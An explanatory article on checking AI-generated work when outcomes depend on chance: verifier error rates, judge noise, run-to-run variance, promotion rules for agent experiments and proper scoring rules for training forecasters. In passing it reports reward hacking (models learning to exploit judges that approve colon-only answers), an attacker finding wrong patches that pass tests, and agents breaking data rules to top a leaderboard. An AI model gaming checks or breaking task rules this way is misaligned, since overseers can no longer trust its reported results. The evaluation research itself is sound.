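# Checking AI-generated work when outcomes depend on chance

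## What a verifier does, and where chance enters

Verifying AI-generated work means finding out whether it is good, such as whether a program runs, a proof holds, or a plan is worth following. For some work, a machine can settle this. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check a proof and accept it only if every step follows. The kernel gives the same answer each time it checks the same proof, and nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

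Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of rain in Paris tomorrow, and it rains. That one outcome can't establish whether the forecast was good. The rain supports it over a rival forecast of 60% by only 7 to 6, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to rain. If the day had stayed dry, the rival would have come out ahead by 4 to 3, but 70% might still have been the best number anyone could give. Much of the work people want from AI resembles a forecast more than a proof. A good treatment plan or recipe for training a neural network can turn out badly, a poor one can succeed by luck, and the person or model who grades the result can also be wrong.

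### Two kinds of error

The generator is the model or agent that produces the work. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores the work, such as a test, an experiment, a person or another model. Ground truth is the fact about the work's quality that the verifier should report.

Somebody has to choose the ground truth, even for proofs. Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement captures the problem its author had in mind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. Similarly, accepting a correct exam answer that rests on bad reasoning is a mistake if the ground truth is "valid reasoning", but not if it is "right final answer".

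Once the ground truth is fixed, a verifier that only accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways: it can accept bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). Take 1,000 programs, of which half work, and a test suite that gives these verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good programs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Bad programs | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

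The true-positive rate is the share of good work that the verifier accepts, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The remaining 10%, the good work it rejects, is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of bad work that it accepts, here 100 of 500, or 20%. The Youden index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.7 here. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts good and bad work equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and one with a negative J accepts bad work more often than good.

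None of these numbers is quite what a user wants to know, which is how far to trust a program that has passed. That is precision, the share of accepted work that is good: 450 of 550, or 82%. And precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Give the same test suite a harder set of problems, on which only 100 programs in 1,000 work. It accepts 90 of the good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones, so precision drops to a third, although the test suite has not changed at all. If only 10 in 1,000 work, precision is about 4%. In general, with a share *p* of good work,

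precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When good work is rare, the false-positive rate dominates this fraction. That is awkward, because hard problems, on which the generator seldom succeeds, are where people most want a verifier to pick out the successes.

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for three verifiers of mathematical answers, and these rates show how much this can matter. The last two columns are calculated from the rates using the formula above.

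| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Precision if half the work is good | Precision if a tenth is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Language model as verifier | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 71% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 97% | 77% |

The second and third rows have similar values of J and very different precision on hard problems. (The comparison is rough. The first two rows come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the third from sets whose wrong answers researchers had made by corrupting right ones.)

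### Three sources of chance

A confusion table treats each piece of work as either good or bad and each verdict as given. In practice, chance enters at three points, and repetition helps with each to a different extent.

Outcome noise means that the same work can succeed once and fail the next time. A drug that cures 60% of patients will fail in the other 40%, and one failure is weak evidence about the doctor who prescribed it. Repetition, where possible, averages out the noise. A trial with 400 patients estimates the cure rate to within about 5 percentage points. But an election or a merger happens only once, so the best option is to pool many different forecasts from the same source and score them with a proper scoring rule, which gives honestly reported probabilities the best expected score. The pooled score grades the forecaster more than any single forecast.

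The verdict also varies, even on the same work and the same evidence, and this variation is judging noise. Language models now grade much of the open-ended output of other models, and the usual precautions are to fix the judge's version and to set its temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, took both precautions and ran each judge ten times on identical inputs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts where the judge picks the better of two answers, the main judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) still changed its verdict at a rate of 4.9%. The changes were concentrated in close calls. Among items where the verdict changed at all, the rate was about 40%, which implies that the verdict changed on roughly one item in eight. Another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a rate of only 0.13%. Without the precautions, the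 noise can be larger. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges at a temperature of 1 changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, and one reached 56% on a single reasoning question.

Averaging removes most of this variation. Across Ayyagari's ten re-runs, the set of models at the top of the main judge's ranking never changed. But averaging one judge's results can't remove its disagreement with other judges. Ayyagari listed 15 head-to-head results that one would expect from sources such as vendors' own product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve held in every re-run of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them.

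Finally, the generator's own output varies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate workplace software. On one of its tasks, an expense reimbursement, Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 all three times, which looks more like a fixed weakness than bad luck. In long tasks like this, an early mistake changes everything after it. The obvious remedy is to average several runs, but according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers run an agent once per task and report the share it solved.

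Even here, re-running removes only some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's own sampling and shrinks with more runs on the same questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and doesn't shrink with more runs. If the questions happen to suit a model, it keeps that advantage however many times it answers them. Data noise was the larger problem in Ayyagari's rankings of ten models. Between four and six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to tell from chance because of the limited sample of prompts, not the judge.

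### Errors that come back

A checker with no judging noise can still be wrong. One that compares strings may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. These are systematic errors, meaning wrong verdicts that are tied to some feature of the work or the task and so recur when someone repeats the check. A random error doesn't depend on any feature of the work other than whether it is good.

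The two can have the same rate and very different consequences. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of bad work. If the errors are random and independent, a bad piece of work passes two checks in a row only 4% of the time. If they are systematic, the same fifth of the bad work passes however often one checks. (Real errors fall in between. Ayyagari's judge flipped mostly on close calls, so its errors on re-run were neither fully fixed nor spread evenly over the items.)

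Verifiers make systematic errors in ordinary use. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that a deployed software test suite's false positives persisted on particular tasks. Some language-model judges will approve a response that contains only a colon, and a model rewarded for this during training will produce more colons. A systematic false acceptance that a model in training can learn to produce is called an exploitable false positive. J doesn't distinguish it from harmless random error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers planted different patterns of error in a verifier and found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted well how training would go.

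### Verifier's law

How much does all this matter for what AI learns to do? The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed an answer in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to verify. Others are about equal, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and some are the wrong way round: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and it would take years to find out whether it does people good. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks this down into five conditions:

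1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible, which Wei calls low noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree.

The fourth condition covers both random and systematic error, which is a weakness because the two behave very differently. People can make a task meet the conditions better by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases in advance, which turns a tedious check into a quick one.

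Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so this record provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is improving quickly at those tasks too, perhaps with a lag of a couple of years. On a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 could complete none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Models' scores for philosophical arguments have also moved steadily closer to those of experts. These results are evidence against a strict reading of the law, on which AI improves only where checking is quick and exact. The case against Wei's own version, in which verifiability is a matter of degree, is weaker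 because each of Todd's benchmarks still needed some check to produce a score.

### Why some work is hard to check

Work can be hard to verify for several reasons. Some work takes a lot of effort to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, but it can be done with enough resources, and good timing reduces the effort. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes building test tasks out of software jobs that engineers have just finished, because the engineer can then grade an AI's attempt with little extra effort. Other work is slow to check. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Outcome noise is a problem again here, because the company followed one strategy and never saw how the alternatives would have gone.

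For some tasks, the direct check is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving an untested drug to a patient is very informative but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. The note raises the concern that there might be no usable option in between for research on controlling very capable AI.

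Poems pose a different problem. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) excludes artistic work on the grounds that its evaluation depends on social norms and personal feeling. Polling a thousand readers can still produce a stable average, but that average measures what readers like. If there is no ground truth beyond their preferences, the false-positive rate is undefined.

A harder case lies between the two, where there is a correct answer but people reliably misjudge it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses "fuzzy" for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Hiring more reviewers is possible, but if they share the flaw, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

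### Is the check usable?

A check can be noisy, slow or both and still be worth having. Whether a particular one is usable comes down to five questions.

1. Do its verdicts track quality? This needs a sample of work whose quality somebody has established by better and usually costlier means. The answer key can be wrong too: in one sample of database-query tasks that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% had annotation errors.

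2. Are its error rates known on this generator's output? Rates measured elsewhere may not carry over. In one study in the survey, as the generator got stronger, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%.

3. Do its errors recur on repetition? If they do, re-running the check buys little, and systematic false positives also put a ceiling on what anyone can gain by drawing more candidates and keeping those that pass.

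4. Can the generator learn to trigger them? An error rate on ordinary work can understate what a determined search will find. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

5. Is it fine enough to detect the difference at stake? A check that easily separates a working agent from a broken one may be useless for choosing between two good ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

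## Repeating a noisy test

An engineer changes one setting in a program that trains a language model, and the score improves slightly. The change may have helped, or the run may have been lucky. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a new seed gives a new score even when the code stays the same. The engineer can run both versions again. This is the easiest kind of chance to deal with because there is one candidate, one incumbent (the current best version), and a test that anyone can repeat. Repeating the test means producing a new outcome rather than asking the same judge to reassess an old one.

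### How many runs a difference takes

The standard deviation of single runs, σ, measures how far a run typically lands from the long-run average. The average of *n* independent runs varies less, with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, called the standard error. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs. In a comparison both averages are noisy, so with *n* runs of each version (or "arm"), the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*n*).

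Suppose the candidate is better by half a standard deviation (0.5σ). The worse version still comes out ahead 36% of the time with one run per arm, and 27% of the time with three. In a conventional test at the 5% level, a difference is significant only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the two versions are equal. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% "power"), the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the threshold plus 0.84 so that 80% of results exceed it. With *n* runs per arm, the standard error of the gap is σ√(2/*n*), so setting 0.5σ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*) gives *n* = 2 × (2.8/0.5)², or about 63 runs per arm.

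Here is the same calculation for other differences, assuming normally distributed noise:

| True difference | Runs per arm for 80% power | Worse version ahead after one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 8% |
| σ | 16 | 24% |
| σ/2 | 63 | 36% |
| σ/4 | 252 | 43% |

The comparison takes fewer runs if the incumbent has already run so often that its average is practically exact. Then only the candidate's noise matters, and 32 runs of the candidate are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

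Differences between agents are often smaller than the variation between identical runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* tested six pairings of coding agent and model, running each 52 times on the same task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was AUC, the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107). When agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker agent led in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091. With about 150 runs per model, that gain was 7.1 standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons that used one run of each.

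Setting the model's temperature to zero is not a good way to remove noise from tests of agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each of its configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of identical runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero, because the hardware and software that run the model still introduce tiny numerical differences. On one task, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens (word fragments) before the wording of the model's reasoning differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Lowering the temperature can also change the behavior being tested. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual setting and 20.4% at zero.

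### Pairing

When a test consists of many tasks, it helps to give both versions the same tasks and compare their scores task by task. Some tasks are hard for both versions, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing the scores on *n* tasks lowers the variance of the difference by 2Cov(*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*, where *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the two versions' expected scores on a task. Pairing therefore helps most when the same tasks are hard for both versions.

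With pass/fail tasks, only those where the two versions disagree are informative. If the versions disagree on a share *q* of *n* tasks and their true pass rates differ by Δ, the standard error of the measured difference is √((*q* − Δ²)/*n*), according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). For two agents that each solve about half of 500 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points in an unpaired test. If they disagree on only 10% of the tasks, a paired test reduces it to 1.4 points, and an unpaired test would need five times as many tasks to match that.

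Pairing and repetition complement each other because pairing removes noise from task difficulty and repetition removes noise from the model's sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calculates their effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, a gap between two models must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either method alone lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

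Miller's formula for the number of questions makes the division of labour explicit:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two *z* terms are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the models' expected scores. σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the noise in single answers, and only these shrink when each model answers every question *K* times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The example takes ω² to be 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which would make the figures 12.9 and 6.8.)

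### Error bars in practice

Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Counting related observations as independent can cause this. For example, the 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems in ten languages each. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 when grouping them by problem. It is easy to make the same mistake with repeated runs by counting ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent observations.

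Current guidance is fairly consistent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a power calculation before running anything, then a paired test that suits the metric. For pass/fail results, that is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two arms disagree. For training runs with different seeds, it recommends Welch's t-test instead, which allows the arms to have different amounts of noise. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates the power calculation and the grouping of related questions, and corrects for the number of models compared. Under the NeurIPS conference checklist, reproduced in *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation an error bar covers and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error, which differ by a factor of about seven with 52 runs.

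### A cheap promotion rule

Sixty-three runs per idea is too many for a system that tries dozens of ideas. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, describe a team of AI agents that runs machine-learning experiments and builds on one shared incumbent. If the team promotes a change that was merely lucky, every later comparison uses a corrupted baseline, which they call "champion pollution". Their defence is a three-part rule, which the system applies after a single run of the candidate:

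1. If the gain over the incumbent exceeds 2σ, promote the candidate.
2. If the gain is positive but no more than 2σ, run the candidate once more with a new seed, and promote it if that run also beats the incumbent.
3. If there is no gain, reject it.

Suppose a change has no effect, the noise is normally distributed, and the incumbent's recorded score is exactly right. The first run scores more than 2σ above the incumbent with probability 0.023. It scores between 0 and 2σ above with probability 0.477, and the rerun then beats the incumbent half the time. The rule therefore promotes 0.023 + 0.477 × 0.5, or about 26%, of useless changes. About nine-tenths of these mistakes come from the rerun, where any score above the incumbent's is enough.

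| True effect of the change | Promoted if any gain counts | Promoted by the AutoScientists rule |
|---|---|---|
| −σ | 16% | 3% |
| −σ/2 | 31% | 10% |
| None | 50% | 26% |
| +σ/2 | 69% | 50% |
| +σ | 84% | 73% |
| +2σ | 98% | 97% |

The rule is good at stopping harmful changes but mediocre at stopping useless ones. In practice, it can do worse than the table shows. If the incumbent's score comes from a single noisy run, the false-promotion rate rises to about 34%. The estimate of σ is also unreliable. The system calculates it from the pairs of runs that the second step produces, starting at three pairs and fixing the value at five. With five pairs, the estimate can easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 times the true value, which moves the false-promotion rate between 25% and 35% when the incumbent's score is exact.

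Requiring more successful reruns lets fewer useless changes through, but inefficiently. A rule requiring four successful reruns in a row would promote 5% of useless changes and only 21% of changes worth half a standard deviation. Averaging all five runs, with the threshold set to promote the same 5% of useless changes, would catch about 30% of the changes worth half a standard deviation, because an average uses the size of each gain as well as its sign.

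Gao and colleagues tested the system on a small language model that trains in five minutes and is scored by how well it predicts text. Starting from an already tuned program, the agents ran 93 experiments, accepted seven changes and improved the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730 (lower is better). With σ at about 0.0007, the total gain is nearly 7σ. If none of the changes had any real effect, the luckiest of 93 runs would typically show a gain of about 2.5σ, so at least some of the accepted changes almost certainly worked. But the average gain was about one σ per change, too small for one or two runs to confirm any of them individually. One of the seven is "a noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which sounds like a new measurement rather than a better program.

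False promotions can accumulate. In *Regimes* (2026), a self-improvement loop made one promotion with a measured gain of 9 points but ended that run 1 point above where it began.

### A stricter audit

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) allow the search to overestimate results, then audit the outcome. Their agent tunes programs that train neural networks to steer a spacecraft. One task is to reach a target, and another is to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The audit has three parts.

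First, they run a fixed baseline configuration on ten seeds to measure its mean and standard deviation (σ). They then rerun the leading candidates on ten fresh seeds, a step called reseeded verification, and report the new average instead of the original best score. A candidate passes if this average beats the baseline by at least 2σ and all ten runs satisfy the safety constraint, if there is one. Finally, they undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which matter, remove the rest, and check the resulting version on fresh seeds too.

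Requiring a 2σ gain from an average of ten runs is much stricter than requiring it from one. A candidate with no real gain would pass less than once in a thousand tries, if its runs are as noisy as the baseline's. But a candidate with a real gain of one σ would pass only about 7% of the time. Most of the seven AutoScientists changes would probably have failed this test individually, although the seven together could pass it against the starting program. For small gains, a sensible compromise may be to promote each change after light testing and then verify the accumulated result properly.

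Both spacecraft results passed easily, by 15.0σ for the target task and 5.2σ for docking. Reseeding also changed which docking configuration won. The one with the best single run, 0.33 (lower is better), averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds, so a wider network that averaged 0.38 with much less variation replaced it. On the target task, removing any one of four edits seemed to have no effect, but removing all four nearly doubled the average error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so Jain and Linares kept them.

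The 15σ figure is less impressive than it looks because the baseline was poor. The baseline missed the target by 4.04 metres on average, and the best of 60 random configurations, at 0.635 metres, was already 13σ better. The baseline's σ also became too coarse a unit as the search went on. It was 0.26 metres, while the final configuration varied by only 0.007 metres, so an edit could matter a great deal to the final policy and still be a small fraction of σ. Noise depends on the configuration as well as the task, so it needs measuring again when the best configuration so far changes.

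### What more runs can't fix

Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error that every run shares, and it can make the error harder to notice. The standard error reflects only the variation between runs, so it shrinks as runs are added and the wrong answer looks more certain.

The flight-delay experiment shows how large a shared error can be. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the main test used other flights from the same year. On that test, the programs that followed the rules beat the starting code by 0.0280 on average, and none did worse than it. On flights from 2007, the average gain was 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the starting code. Repeating the 2006 test could not have revealed this, because every repeat would have used flights from that year.

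Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem of cheating either. Ten of the 312 runs in the main comparison broke the task's data rules, such as by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. More runs would have put more cheats at the top. Reading the delivered code for violations before ranking the runs did help.

Even an honest run can produce a score that measures the wrong thing. The task description listed one of the agents' inputs as each flight's scheduled departure time, but it was actually the time the flight left, which nobody has when forecasting a delay in advance. The comparison between agents is still fair because they all had the same input, but more runs would not show how well these programs predict delays before departure.

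## Scoring forecasts and decisions whose outcome happens once

An election can't be rerun, so a forecaster's score has to be an average over many different events. Whether that average is meaningful depends on how each forecast is scored.

### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability. A forecast of *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln *p* if the event happened and ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't, so higher is better.

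Suppose the event has a true probability *q*. The expected Brier score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*pq* + *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The remainder, *q*(1 − *q*), is outcome noise, which is the same for every forecaster and largest for events with even odds.

This makes the Brier score proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Absolute error is a plausible alternative, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

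The log score is also proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but a forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

The difference between the Brier and log scores matters when the score is only part of a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance *r* of being right and the model reports *r*, the expected reward is *r* − *r*(1 − *r*) = *r*², which always rises as *r* rises. With the log score in place of the Brier term, the expected reward is *r* + *r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). That is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and −0.19 for one that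 is right half the time, so a model whose best answer has an even chance of being right would get a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

The Brier term was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier term added. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 63.0% to 62.1%.

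### How much luck a score contains

Return to the forecasts of 70% and 60% for rain in Paris, and suppose that the true chance is 70%. Their Brier scores are:

| | If it rains (70%) | If it stays dry (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Forecast of 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lead of the better forecast | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

The worse forecast scores better 30% of the time. The better one leads by only 0.01 on average, and its lead has a standard deviation of 0.092 across questions. Over *n* such questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√*n*, so the expected lead equals two standard errors at about 340 questions. An 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires about 660 questions.

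More generally, showing that a forecast is off by *d* takes about 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*² questions by the same two-standard-error standard. Detecting an error of 5 percentage points instead of 10 would take over 1,300 questions. Switching to the log score doesn't help, since the original comparison would then take about 350. All of these figures assume that the questions are independent, so they don't apply to 340 questions about the same election.

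If somebody knew *q*, a single question would be enough to compare the two forecasts. Their errors would be 0 and 0.1, with no luck to average out.

### Training on coin flips

A model that learns to forecast by reinforcement learning has the same problem, because its reward on each training question depends on a single outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) measured how much this hurts training by constructing events with known probabilities. Levy took school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. A problem with the answer 60 became an event with a 60% chance of happening, and a random draw set the target to 100 or 0.

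Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, was then trained under three conditions. One rewarded it for getting close to the exact answer, one for getting close to the result of the coin flip, and one only for writing its answer in the right format. The test measured how often it gave the original answer.

In one of the first two runs, the model trained on flips ended up close to the format-only model, but in the other, which used different flips, it was closer to the model trained on exact answers. So Levy repeated the flip condition with more seeds. After 512 examples, the model trained on flips was right about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, compared with 75% for the model trained on exact answers and about 67.5% for the format-only model.

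Levy concludes that the flips usually did harm. The evidence is weak, because the shortfall against the format-only model is only one standard deviation and the format-only figure comes from a single run. The 10-point shortfall against exact answers is much more convincing. Levy also estimates that knowing the true probabilities makes training faster by orders of magnitude, which is at least consistent with the difference between one question and 340.

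But some of the damage may have come from the training algorithm. Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR. The model produces a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Standard GRPO also divides the difference between each answer's score and that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division removes the incentive to report honest probabilities that a proper scoring rule is meant to provide.

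To see why, suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's group consists of the forecasts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Calculating the average push that training gives each forecast, using the Brier score, gives:

| Forecast | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Dividing by the spread of the scores makes training favour a forecast of 0.8 over the honest one. The three scores are further apart when the event fails to happen, which is when the overconfident forecast is penalised, so the division shrinks that penalty. Training then rewards forecasts roughly by how often they score best, and the highest forecast does so 70% of the time. Once the model has moved up to 0.8, the same effect pushes its forecast higher again.

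In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, models trained with standard GRPO ended up forecasting the lowest or highest probability available, with a calibration error of 0.24. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards brought the error below 0.01. The same pattern appeared with a language model that predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy hardly differed, because a forecast only has to be on the right side of 50% to count as accurate.

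In October 2026 Levy added a note to the thesis acknowledging that it used the standard version and that this weakens its outcome-based results. In the coin-flip test, any push towards 0 or 100 would be especially harmful, because every correct answer lay between 25 and 75. The 10-point gap therefore probably overstates the harm from outcome noise alone.

### Training on real events

Training on real outcomes works when the division is removed and there are enough questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and about 100,000 machine-generated ones, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question only once, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcome. The questions were in chronological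 order, each with news headlines from before the forecast date.

The overconfidence problem appeared here as well. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without dividing by the spread, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The best model used a related algorithm that also skips this division, added penalties for nonsense, and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market's prices.

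Levy also tried training models on resolved questions, but they ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes. The division probably isn't the cause, since it pushes forecasts away from 50%. But the models also had to find their own evidence in old versions of Wikipedia articles, which may have been too hard for them.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than whether the model is trained on outcomes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions drawn from news events. They used five proper scoring rules in turn, without the division, and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

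| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204.

Proper scoring rules differ in how much weight they give to different decision thresholds, as the two beta rules show. One person might take an umbrella if the forecast chance of rain exceeds 20%, and another might move a wedding indoors if it exceeds 60%. A proper score adds up the losses from wrong decisions across all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight between 30% and 70%, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%, which may be why it did worst on questions where most events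 didn't happen. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities.

The differences among the other four rules are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three seeds, the small differences in overall performance changed with the seed. The types of error were more consistent across seeds, with less random variation in the log-trained model's forecasts and more information about what would happen in the Brier-trained model's. Averaging several forecasts can reduce random variation but can't add missing information, so the Brier-trained model may be the better choice when repeated sampling is practical.

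### Market prices as targets

A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Scoring a forecast against that price instead of the outcome avoids both the randomness of a single result and the wait for it, but assumes that the market is right.

After the coin-flip experiment, Levy trained Qwen models on the prices of the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, giving them a short AI-written summary of the news on each. Levy graded each forecast by its expected log score, treating the market price as the true probability. Always forecasting 50% scores −0.69. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no such training, scored −0.62.

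| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
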